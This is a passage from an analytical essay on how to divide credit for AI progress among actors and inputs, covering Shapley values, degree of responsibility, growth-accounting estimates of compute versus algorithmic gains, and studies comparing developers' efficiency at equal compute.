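### Who counts as one actor

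The shares also depend on how we list the actors. Suppose we list the hardware supplier as two firms, a chip designer and the foundry that manufactures the chips, and that neither achieves anything without the other. All three groups together still gain 12 months. But the 5 months that the developer and the hardware gained jointly are now split among three actors, two of which are hardware firms, so hardware's share of them rises from a half to two-thirds. Its share of the final 2 months rises from a third to a half.

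Each hardware firm gets 2.67 months, so the total for hardware rises from 4.17 to 5.33. The developer's share falls from 6.17 to 5.17, and the product's from 1.67 to 1.50.

Merging two actors can also change their share of the credit. If one company owns both the developer and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the two count as a single actor that gains 4 months alone and 12 with the hardware. Its Shapley value is 7.5 months, compared with a total of 7.83 when the developer and the product are counted separately.

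If the two hardware firms are rivals instead, and either could supply everyone, hardware's total credit falls to 3 months, or 1.5 per firm. Each firm's but-for contribution is zero. A second supplier therefore greatly reduces the first's share if it could have done the same job, but raises the hardware sector's total share if it does a different job that is also essential.

Sempere noticed the effect in his own example of a vaccination campaign. A government vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity raises this to 3.5 million by sending reminders. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 people. If we count the government as ten agencies, all necessary, the charity's share drops to about 45,000, although it sent the same reminders to the same people.

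Fixing the list of actors in advance would avoid this, but there is no obvious place to end the list. Suppose we add the people who wrote the models' training text, and that none of the three original actors could have gained anything without them. By the same calculation, the writers get 4.33 months, more than anyone else, and the developer's share falls to 3.83. Ozzie Gooen points out, in a set of puzzles included in Sempere's second essay, that a complete list would also have to include everyone's parents. Sempere would like a rule that didn't have to distinguish Newton from the apple said to have fallen near him, but he doubts that a coherent one exists.

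He concludes that this is a kind of impossibility theorem. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, so they are incompatible with any property it lacks, such as giving a group the same total credit however one divides it into actors. This follows directly, but it shows only that we have to give up either that property or at least one of the axioms. For claims about AI, I would not give much weight to a Shapley value unless whoever calculated it also reports how it changes under a few sensible lists of actors.

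But-for contributions depend much less on which actors are listed. The developer's is 11 months whether the hardware comes from one firm or two, and whether or not we list the writers. We can also calculate them for groups. Removing the product and the hardware together loses 10 months, less than the sum of the 4 and 8 months lost by removing each separately, because the joint figure counts their shared gain only once. If there are two rival suppliers, removing either one loses nothing, but removing both loses 8 months. A few group estimates like these would often be more informative than one set of shares.

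### Degree of responsibility

A third approach measures how close an actor came to being necessary. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) begins with elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters was decisive. If the candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no voter was decisive, yet it seems wrong to say that none of them caused the victory.

Their solution is to count how many other facts would have to change before the outcome depended on the actor. If the smallest such number is $k$, the actor's *degree of responsibility* is

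$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

An actor who wasn't a cause gets zero. In the 6–5 election, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

Suppose one company releases a chatbot and a rival has an equally good one ready to release a week later. The outcome to explain is that the public has a chatbot by the end of the month. The rival would have brought this about without the first company. It takes one change, removing the rival's chatbot, to make the outcome depend on the first company, so the first company's degree of responsibility is 1/2. With four rivals ready, it would take four changes, and the degree would be 1/5. The rivals' degree is zero, since the first company's chatbot is the one that reached the public in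 time.

The degree of responsibility depends on which changes we allow. Suzy's rock, for example, reached the bottle just before Billy's. If we imagine that Billy doesn't throw, her degree is 1/2. If we instead hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, then without Suzy's throw the bottle survives. No other fact has to change, so her degree is 1. Chockler and Halpern consider this second comparison somewhat unreasonable, because Billy throws accurately in it and still misses. They allow for a limit on which changes are permitted, which brings her degree back to 1/2.

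The equivalent for the chatbots is to imagine that the first company releases nothing and the rival still keeps its finished product in the laboratory. That would be strange if the rival was eager to launch, but quite plausible if it was worried about embarrassing mistakes, in which case the substitute was not really ready. So the choice between 1/2 and 1 depends on the same evidence about the rival's plans that we would need to estimate a date shift.

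Often we won't know whether a substitute was ready, so we can average over the possibilities. If there was an even chance that a rival was ready, the expected degree is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times 1=\tfrac34$. Chockler and Halpern use a similar average to define blame, but with the probabilities the actor had, or should have had, before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

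The degree of responsibility is a useful measure of redundancy, and it has also been proposed as a way to check how well a system would survive the failure of its parts. But it is a poor measure of how much anyone sped up AI. A company that brought progress forward by one day has a degree of 1 if it had no substitute, while a company that brought it forward by five years has a degree of 1/2 if it had a single substitute. The degrees also don't add up to a fixed total. For the six winning voters in the 6–5 election, they add up to 6.

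### Past credit and the next decision

In his first essay, Sempere argued that the Shapley value is fair and also that people who want to do good should maximise it instead of their but-for contribution. In his main example, Alice and Bob each have \$1,000 to give away. A shared project needs both donations and produces 15 units of good, while two smaller projects need one donation each and produce 10 units apiece. If both give to the shared project, each can correctly claim a difference of 15, because the project would have failed without that person's donation. If they fund the smaller projects, each can claim only 10, though the total is 20 units instead of 15. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the shared project and 10 for a smaller one, so a donor who maximises it will prefer the better outcome.

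The philosopher Toby Ord replied, in a comment that Sempere quotes, that this works only while both donors are still deciding. If Bob has already paid for the shared project, Alice can add 15 units by funding it too, or 10 elsewhere. If she simply compares shares, she will choose the 10 over her 7.5 share of the joint project, which predictably makes the world worse. Ord suggested using Shapley values only among people whose decisions are still open, and treating everything else as background.

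Sempere answered that the disagreement was about how to make decisions when other people can predict one's choices. If Alice always adds money to whatever Bob has already funded, Bob can commit early to his favourite project and get her to fund it too. This gives Alice a good reason to care about her reputation. But the effect on Bob's later behaviour is a consequence of what she does, so she can include it in an ordinary but-for comparison.

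The philosopher Derek Parfit attacked the idea of shared credit in 1984. In one of his cases, four people can save a hundred lives, but only if all four join the rescue. One of them could instead save fifty lives alone. If credit is shared equally, that person gets credit for 25 lives by joining and 50 by leaving, so equal sharing favours leaving, even though fifty more people would die. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) treats this case as decisive and holds that there is no reason why the credit due to several people should add up to the total benefit.

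As Sempere points out, Parfit's case is a counterexample to equal shares but not to the Shapley value. A rescuer who could save fifty people alone adds more to most groups than the other three do. That rescuer's Shapley value is 62.5 lives for joining them and 50 for leaving, which favours joining.

*Cooperative or competitive altruism*, an essay that defends Shapley values, gives the example of three teams working on vaccines, each with an independent 50% chance of success. If the other two are trying, a team makes the difference only when it succeeds and they both fail, a 12.5% chance. The essay argues that if every team used this figure, all three might give up on a vaccine well worth having. A commenter replied that 12.5% is correct only if the other two will certainly try, and that each team's chance of making the difference is higher if the others might give up.

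The same commenter gave an example in which a success is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2. One team has an expected net gain of $0.5\times8-2=2$. Two teams also have a net gain of 2, but three have only $0.875\times 8-6=1$. Yet if all three try, each team's Shapley value is about 2.33 units before costs, which is more than the 2 it spends. Teams that join whenever their share exceeds their cost will therefore all join and waste money. The third team's but-for contribution is only 1 unit, which is less than its cost, so a team using that measure would correctly stay out.

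The debate is much easier if we separate dividing credit for the past from deciding what to do next. A comment on *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* draws this distinction, and Sempere's second essay comes close to it. He admits in the essay that his enthusiasm has cooled, and he lists attributing a past result and coordinating a future one among several uses that people should not confuse.

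The critics seem right to me about decisions. In the invented case, a government considering whether to close the hardware supplier needs to know that this would set progress back by 8 months, or less if a substitute appeared. The supplier's Shapley value of 4.17 months does not predict the effect of closing it, though it might be a fair basis for dividing a prize among the three actors.

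## How much progress came from computing power and how much from better methods

Better models come partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. Economists use a standard method called *growth accounting* to divide growth between causes like these. They originally applied it to the growth of a country's output, subtracting the parts due to additional workers and machines and attributing the rest, called the *residual*, to higher productivity.

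Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that researchers can't observe algorithmic progress in AI directly, so they usually estimate it as the rise in capability that growth in training compute does not explain.

### From a score to a residual

To find how much progress came from better methods, we first measure how capability rises with compute when the method stays the same, using a family of models of different sizes trained with one recipe. We then compare the best models from two dates, calculate how much improvement the extra compute would have brought by itself, and attribute the rest to better methods.

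In an invented case, tenfold more compute adds 10 points to a model's score if nothing else changes. Over six years, training compute grows 100-fold and the best score rises by 30 points. Compute explains 20 of them. The other 10 are what a further tenfold increase in compute would have added, so algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold and effective compute a thousandfold. On a logarithmic scale, the shares are

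$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 1000} = \frac{2}{3} \quad\text{for compute and}\quad \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1000} = \frac{1}{3} \quad\text{for methods.}$$

These are not the shares of effective compute that would be lost without each input. Without the extra compute, effective compute would have grown tenfold instead of a thousandfold, a loss of 99%. Without the better methods, it would have grown 100-fold, a loss of 90%. Those percentages add up to more than 100%, but the losses in points, 20 and 10, add up to the whole.

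Measuring the delay from losing each source of progress gives a different split again. At the same steady rates, a thousandfold rise would have taken nine years with compute alone, three years longer than with both. With better methods alone it would have taken eighteen years, twelve years longer than with both, so losing the growth in compute causes four times the delay of losing the better methods. "Two-thirds", "99%" and "twelve years" all describe the contribution of compute in the same example.

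These figures assume that researchers would have found the same methods, and gained as much from them, if compute had not grown. They also assume that the measurements are right. The residual includes every unmeasured influence, so if a developer used twice as much compute as outsiders believe, its methods will look twice as efficient as they are.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The best-known attempt to apply this to language models is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models had all the information needed for the analysis. They measured performance by perplexity, where lower is better.

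They started from a *scaling law*, a formula for how a model improves with size and training text, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind laboratory had published in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$L$ is the *loss*, which is the logarithm of perplexity. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model has, because no model can predict text with certainty. The other two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

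To include better methods, Ho and colleagues let the effective size of the model and of its text grow with the year of publication $Y$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}.$$

A 2020 model thus counts as if it were larger and trained on more data than a 2015 model with the same actual $N$ and $D$. Because training compute is roughly $6ND$, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add. For example, if methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months, since $\tfrac{1}{24}+\tfrac{1}{12}=\tfrac{1}{8}$.

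The researchers compared about 90 versions of this formula by leaving out one model at a time and checking how well each version predicted it. They concluded that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, they estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold. (Their data begin in 2012, but 2014 is the date of the earliest model whose training compute they knew.)

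The estimate of the halving time is very imprecise. The first version of the paper, in March 2024, gave a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, and the final version gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Over nine years, a halving time of 22 months implies a gain of only about 30-fold, while the 6.1 months from the final version's preferred formula implies more than 200,000-fold. A halving time of 2 months implies a gain too large to be right, and Ho and colleagues were also sceptical of the fastest estimates.

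Training compute grew even more over the same period, by about a million-fold according to the paper's text and 17 million-fold according to one of its charts. With a 22,000-fold gain from methods, compute's logarithmic share is 58% using the first figure and 62% using the second. A large error in an input changes a logarithmic share fairly little, but the gain from methods is so uncertain that its share could still vary widely. If compute grew a million-fold, methods' share would be 20% with a 30-fold gain and 47% with a 200,000-fold gain.

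Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide credit among inputs, rather than actors, for the fall in perplexity between pairs of models. From a 2012 model to OpenAI's GPT-3, larger model size accounted for 50% of the improvement, more text for 26% and better methods for 24%. From a 2018 model to GPT-3, better methods accounted for only 7%. They summarise the results as 60–95% for scale and 5–40% for methods, although methods account for 44% in their earliest pair, from 2012 to 2016. They call these values illustrative.

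The Transformer, a language model design published in 2017, stood out among the better methods, and nearly all leading models have since used it. It relates all the tokens in a passage to one another at once, whereas earlier designs mostly worked through text one token at a time. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer cut the training compute needed for the same result by a factor of 9.6, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5. This factor is called the *compute-equivalent gain*. On a logarithmic scale, it is 23% of the whole gain from methods, or nearly two years' progress.

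The paper doesn't show that methods began to improve faster at any particular date. The researchers tried cut-off years from 2016 to 2020 and found a pronounced difference only for 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced. They had too little data to detect a modest change.

The estimate has two more serious weaknesses. First, no comparison in the data directly shows a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold; the total comes from extending an average rate over nine years. Second, developers adopted new methods while they were also using more compute, so it is hard to separate the two effects statistically. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could reduce the estimated gain by about a factor of ten, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

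### Newer estimates

Ho and colleagues tried to avoid the second weakness in their *Rosetta Stone* paper of December 2025. They used capability scores built from many benchmarks, and assumed that a model's capability $C_m$ depends on its training compute $F_m$ as follows:

$$C_m = k\,\ln F_m + b.$$

Here $k$ is the gain from more compute under a fixed recipe, and $b$ is the quality of the recipe. They estimated $k$ within families of models that shared algorithms and data and differed only in scale. They then calculated $b$ for each model and looked at how quickly it rose among the most capable ones. They left out "distilled" models, which learn from another model's outputs, because the compute used to train a distilled model doesn't include the compute used to train the model it learned from.

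The average $k$ was 0.168 and $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}\approx 6$ each year. But only three model families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA. The first two showed annual gains of about fivefold and fourfold, while the third, LLaMA 3.1, showed twentyfold. Compute seemed to improve that family less, so the method attributed more of the general progress to better recipes. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold a year.

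The split between computing power and better methods therefore remains almost completely open. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.5-fold, methods would account for 54% of the growth in effective compute if they brought a sixfold annual gain, and 42% if they brought a threefold gain, which roughly matches the 2024 paper. At the ends of the range for the LLaMA families, the share from methods would be zero or 72%.

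Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The 2024 paper covers only the initial training on text, whereas benchmark scores also reflect later training. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates for all stages of training together, including 3.5-fold and tenfold a year.

For the same reason, agreement between estimates may mean little. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists halving times of 8 months from the 2024 paper, 6 months from a guess by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and 7½ months from the falling prices of open models.

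### Taking the methods apart

Running old and new methods under the same conditions shows what better methods and faster computers can each do without the other, which historical records alone cannot show. Johannes Fichte and colleagues did this in 2020 for SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. They ran solvers from 2019 on computers from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The new solvers on old machines solved about as many problems as the old solvers on new machines.

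Gundlach and colleagues did something similar for language models. They first applied the but-for test to individual methods by running *ablations*, experiments that replace one modern component with an older alternative and measure how much more compute the model then needs.

Most components had little effect on the compute needed. In a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a newer way of encoding word order cut compute by a factor of 1.44, and a newer mathematical function inside the network cut it by a factor of 1.17. Different schedules for slowing down learning changed compute by less than 5%. The largest single effect, a factor of 1.87, came from moving a step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a manageable range.

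The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the change to the Transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold total, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain when they compared a model containing all the changes with an old one containing none. On a logarithmic scale, the separate gains add up to about one and a half times the measured total.

A modern car with the engine of a Ford Model T might run far worse than the original Model T did, because the old engine doesn't suit the new parts. Swapping out one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each part contributed to the progress between the two cars. A developer that multiplies its published efficiency gains together could overstate its contribution in the same way.

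Even with generous allowances for improvements they had not tested, such as better training text, the total came to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

### Why scale matters

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gains from better methods grow with compute. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the leading design before the Transformer, at a range of sizes. With every tenfold increase in compute, the part of the loss that training can remove fell by a steady percentage, which was larger for Transformers. This part was proportional to $C^{-0.093}$ for Transformers and $C^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs, where $C$ is training compute.

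The scaling exponents, 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, imply that each tenfold increase in a Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over an LSTM by about 2.4, since $10^{(0.093/0.067)-1}\approx 2.4$. The measured advantage also grew. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By contrast, the improvements made to Transformers after 2017 helped about equally at every size tested.

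A second gain that depends on scale came from dividing compute differently between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. Under their rule, 100 times more compute meant a model about 29 times larger, trained on about 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann's group at DeepMind found in 2022 that model and text should grow about equally, by roughly tenfold each for the same increase in compute. Their rule became known as Chinchilla, after the model they trained to demonstrate it. Kaplan's rule wasted little compute at the scales he had studied, but more and more beyond them.

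To compare their results with the historical record, Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain in 2023 | Logarithmic share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

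Two changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues give for 2012–2023. They suggest that better data, other unmeasured improvements or errors in their own trends could explain the gap.

The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, using roughly $2\times10^{17}$ FLOP. The estimate extrapolates from there to the 2023 figure, which is about 65,000 times larger. Varying the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% gives total gains from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curve must match the measurements at $10^{16}$ FLOP. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might have done better. The Chinchilla gain is calculated from the two rules and assumes that developers followed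 Kaplan's advice until they learned of the better rule.

The evidence that scale matters is stronger than the evidence for any of these totals, because the Transformer's advantage grew within the range the researchers tested. They also report that the two changes still accounted for most of the gain in their sensitivity tests.

### Gains that belong to both

If a method pays off only at scale, its gain depends on the method and the compute together. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the whole gain from better methods at only about 20-fold. Between there and their 2023 figure, compute grows 1.3 million-fold. This is enough to divide the progress into three parts:

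| Source of gain | Factor | Logarithmic share |
|---|---|---|
| More compute with the old methods | 1.3 million× | 63% |
| New methods at the old scale | 20× | 13% |
| Additional gain that needs both | 168× | 23% |

The last factor is the 3,360-fold gain at large scale divided by the 20-fold gain at small scale. Growth accounting that uses the old method as its yardstick assigns this joint gain to methods, raising their share from 13% to 37%. But the joint gain would not have happened without the growth in compute, so a but-for estimate for compute must include it, raising compute's share to 87%. The Shapley value would split the joint gain equally, giving compute 75% and methods 25%. The exact percentages depend on the long extrapolation, but even with better data, it would remain ambiguous how to credit the joint gain.

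The split can depend on how we measure progress, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose we measure the same progress by how much compute a model using the *new* methods would have needed to match the actual model at each date. The earliest model performs only as well as a new-method model with a twentieth of its compute. The final model already uses the new methods, so its compute needs no adjustment. The residual is then 20-fold instead of 3,360-fold, and methods receive 18% of the total.

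Gundlach and colleagues give a more extreme example. They imagine a series of Transformers, each larger than the last, all using the same efficient design that activates only part of the model for each token. Compared with LSTMs, the series becomes about 63% more efficient every year, which looks like rapid algorithmic progress even though nobody has invented anything since the series began. Compared with ordinary Transformers, it is always twice as efficient.

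Chip suppliers and investors played a larger role than a simple split between computing power and methods suggests, because much of the value of existing methods depended on growth in computing power. Without that growth, the field might even have failed to recognise some of these methods, since a method that is barely better in a small experiment is easy to abandon.

### What researchers would have done with less compute

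Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual model, in which capability is simply efficiency multiplied by compute, is wrong. In their appendix they illustrate the alternative with an extreme case:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T)\times T,$$

where $A$ is the quality of the methods and $T$ is training compute. Better methods help only while $A$ is smaller than $T$. Beyond that point, even a brilliant discovery adds nothing until someone builds a larger computer.

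They then suggest another explanation for the pattern. Growing compute may have led developers to look for, and find, methods that work best at large scale. With a fixed amount of compute, they would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. Researchers might instead have kept improving at small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Research tends to go where the available resources make it useful, which economists call "directed technical change."

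If this is right, AI would have lost less progress without the growth in compute than the joint gain implies, because other discoveries would have replaced some of those that needed scale. Fogel allowed for the extra canals Americans would have dug without railroads. An estimate for AI would likewise have to allow for the methods researchers would have looked for if they had fewer chips.

But the appendix gives no estimate of how good these other methods would have been. People with small computers were working on language models throughout the period, yet Gundlach and colleagues found that the improvements independent of scale added up to less than tenfold. This is evidence that good substitutes were scarce, but it is weak because the ablations covered few methods and because far more people might have worked on small models if large ones had been out of reach.

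Cunningham and colleagues write that the experiments "conclusively" show the usual model to be wrong. This seems too strong for tests on models with at most 29 million parameters. Their reply still matters because it shows that even a perfect measurement of how methods behave at each scale would not tell us which methods people would have invented if circumstances had been different.

### From inputs to actors

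The split also ignores that compute and methods help produce each other. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs. The other 90% went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. When such an experiment leads to a better method, growth accounting records the gain under methods, even though finding it took chips. Ho and colleagues note that the Transformer, a better method, may have made it easier to use large amounts of compute well. Some of the money later spent on chips might not have been worth spending on LSTMs.

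The split also cannot show who supplied either input. Training compute rises whether chips improve, an investor pays for more of them, or a developer runs them for longer. A better method counts the same whether the developer invented it, hired someone who knew it, or read about it in a paper. The Chinchilla rule, for instance, came from DeepMind and corrected advice from OpenAI, and any developer could adopt it once it was public. If OpenAI trained a model by the new rule, the gain would count as better methods, with no credit to DeepMind.

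## What individual developers contributed

To see what one developer added, one has to compare its models with other developers' models trained at about the same time and with about the same compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) makes this comparison for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

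### Comparing companies at equal compute

The researchers took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and corrected it for lucky guesses. They calculated training compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. Then they fitted one equation to all the models:

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{company}} + \varepsilon.$$

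$y$ is the score as a fraction and $c$ is training compute. The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of a right answer. On this scale, going from 50% to 69% is the same step as going from 69% to 83%. In the fitted equation, each such step takes ten times as much compute ($\beta_c = 0.79$).

The other terms cover everything except compute. The data is split into three periods, and $\delta$ is what all models from the same period have in common. $\nu$ is how much better a company's models do than those of small developers, given the same compute and period. $\varepsilon$ is the remainder, which is specific to each model.

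Any of these effects can be turned into an amount of compute. A company effect of $\nu$ raises the score as much as multiplying training compute by $10^{\nu/\beta_c}$ would. By the same conversion, shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5, so a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a similar model from the last. Converting the published company effects gives these factors, all relative to small developers:

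| Developer | Compute factor | Clearly better than small developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23 | Yes |
| xAI | 13 | No |
| OpenAI | 10 | No |
| Anthropic | 9 | No |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | Yes |
| Google | 6 | Yes |
| Meta | 5 | Barely |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | No |

The ranking is strange because the top two places go to a chip supplier and a company better known for selling OpenAI's models than for its own. The estimated effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain to be very informative. A rough 95% interval for OpenAI runs from 0.2 to about 550, so OpenAI could be much worse than a small developer or enormously better. Mertens and colleagues normally estimated a separate effect only for companies with more than three models, but they made an exception for these three because their models were so well known.

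Models from the same company also differ a lot in how efficiently they turn compute into performance. Among the ten named developers, after allowing for company and period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of this gap comes from deliberate specialisation and some from experiments that worked better than others.

The researchers used Shapley values to divide the variation in scores. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of it, company effects 14% and shared progress about 7%, leaving 47% to the individual models. Among the 122 models from the ten named developers, compute's share rises to 45%. Lewontin's objection applies to these figures because they describe differences between models. An advance that every developer adopts at once hardly shows up in them.

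### The best models and the smallest ones

The best models matter more than the average one in determining who sped up AI. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model in their last.

A share of a *level* is hard to interpret, because it depends on where one starts counting and the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The change from one model to the next doesn't have this problem. The researchers split it up for the best models, and also for the smallest models from named developers that scored at least 15%. The table gives the changes in log-odds, which don't add up exactly because of rounding:

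| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% against Llama's 30.2%, using about 5,000 times as much compute. By this estimate, the extra compute alone would have produced a larger gap. OpenAI's methods were slightly better than Meta's, but GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models did, and this loss was larger than the company's advantage.

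Among the smallest models, the compute needed for nearly the same performance fell 50-fold. Company methods and shared progress contributed about equally to this drop. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a developer's secret methods mostly help it build small, cheap models and do little to advance the frontier. If so, these methods would have done far more to spread AI than to speed up the development of its most advanced forms.

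### How far to trust the split

The conclusion about the frontier depends on how much compute the best models used, and the figures for compute are poor. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5 or how much text it was trained on. The researchers used a website's guesses for GPT-4.5 and 15 other models. The guess for GPT-4.5 is $10^{27.6}$ FLOP, about 190 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. If it is ten times too high, 0.8 of the 2.9 points credited to compute should go to methods instead.

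Mertens and colleagues tried to address this by repeating the analysis without the 16 guesses. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, and they report that compute is still the main source of progress. But they put DeepSeek-V3 at $10^{25.8}$ FLOP, more than 18 times the $3.4\times10^{24}$ that Epoch calculated. Counting all of the model's 671 billion parameters, instead of the 37 billion it uses for each token, would account for almost exactly this difference.

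By Epoch's figure, DeepSeek-V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. If the rest of the fitted equation stays the same, the extra compute adds 0.5 points of log-odds. The two models' scores, 30.2% and 73.2%, are 1.8 points apart in log-odds, so compute would explain a little over a quarter of the improvement and better methods the rest. (The published breakdown for this pair is also inconsistent, since its parts add up to 1.2 but the total is given as 2.5.) The same overcounting of compute probably explains at least part of DeepSeek's place at the bottom of the league table, which is otherwise surprising for a company known for its efficiency.

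The results also depend heavily on which models are included. When the researchers looked only at the named developers, shared progress fell from 7.5-fold to about 2.2-fold and was statistically indistinguishable from no progress. For the larger half of those developers' models, shared progress was about 51-fold. In that half, ten times more compute raised log-odds by 0.47 instead of 0.79. At that rate, the compute gap between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 accounts for 1.7 points of the 2.5-point improvement, rather than all of it.

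Another difficulty is that models learn from other models. Mertens and colleagues list "teacher models" as a possible part of a company's secret methods, but the compute used to train the teacher isn't counted in the student's total. The $10^{21.4}$ FLOP counted for Nvidia's Minitron 4B would train a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. Nvidia needed so little because it made Minitron by cutting down a larger model it had already trained. Microsoft's small Phi models learned partly from text that larger models had written. The factors of 60 may therefore reflect compute used to train other models as much as Nvidia's or Microsoft's skill.

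The small developers who serve as the baseline have the same advantage. Many developers adjust someone else's finished model, so 770 of the models on the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data are built on 211 base models. If a small firm adapts one of Meta's models and gets a good score, that score counts as the small firm's efficiency in the comparison. Meta's own work then raises the baseline and makes Meta look less impressive.

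Relying on one test is a less serious problem than these. On a set of hard mathematics questions, compute accounted for 75% of the best models' performance at the start and 73% at the end. The factor for shared progress rose from 7.5 to 11, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models widened from 41-fold to 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had trained specifically for mathematics.

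A bigger limitation is that the data stop in March 2025. The researchers also left out ten reasoning models because they could not measure the computing power those models use while answering. When they added these models back, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest source. Reasoning models have since become the leading models, so the 88% for GPT-4.5 is weak evidence of who drove progress in 2026.

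### Ideas that a developer gives away

A company effect measures a developer's advantage over others, which the developer loses if it publishes its best idea and others adopt it. Suppose a developer finds a method that doubles algorithmic efficiency. If it keeps the method secret, its company factor is 2. If it publishes the method and everyone adopts it within the same period, shared progress doubles and the developer's company factor stays at 1. Publishing speeds up AI far more than secrecy does, but it leaves the developer with no measured contribution.

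Economists call such benefits to others *spillovers*. The Transformer, which Google researchers published in June 2017, is probably the largest spillover in the history of language models. Mertens and colleagues use it as their example of shared progress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all built on it, so even a perfect measurement of Google's lead over its rivals would miss most of what Google contributed.

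Google deserves credit for the whole gain from Transformers, however, only if nobody else would have found something similar, and others were fairly close. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had introduced attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, in a translation system in 2014. In May 2017, a month before Google's paper, Facebook researchers published a translation system that combined attention with a design that could also process many words at once during training. Google's team discovered that a model could rely almost entirely on attention. Without them, a delay of a year or two seems more likely than a delay of ten, but this judgement is based on a few related papers, and there is no known record of a second team about to publish the same design.

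OpenAI's main contribution in the following years was to bet on much larger models. In May 2020 it announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Google had published a model with 11 billion parameters in late 2019, and Microsoft had announced one with 17 billion in February 2020. Both companies were scaling up, but neither had tried a model even a tenth the size of GPT-3.

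Within fifteen months of GPT-3, Huawei in China, Naver in South Korea and AI21 Labs in Israel all announced models of about the same size. As with GPT-4, they might have taken longer without OpenAI, which had just shown them that a model of this size was worth the money.

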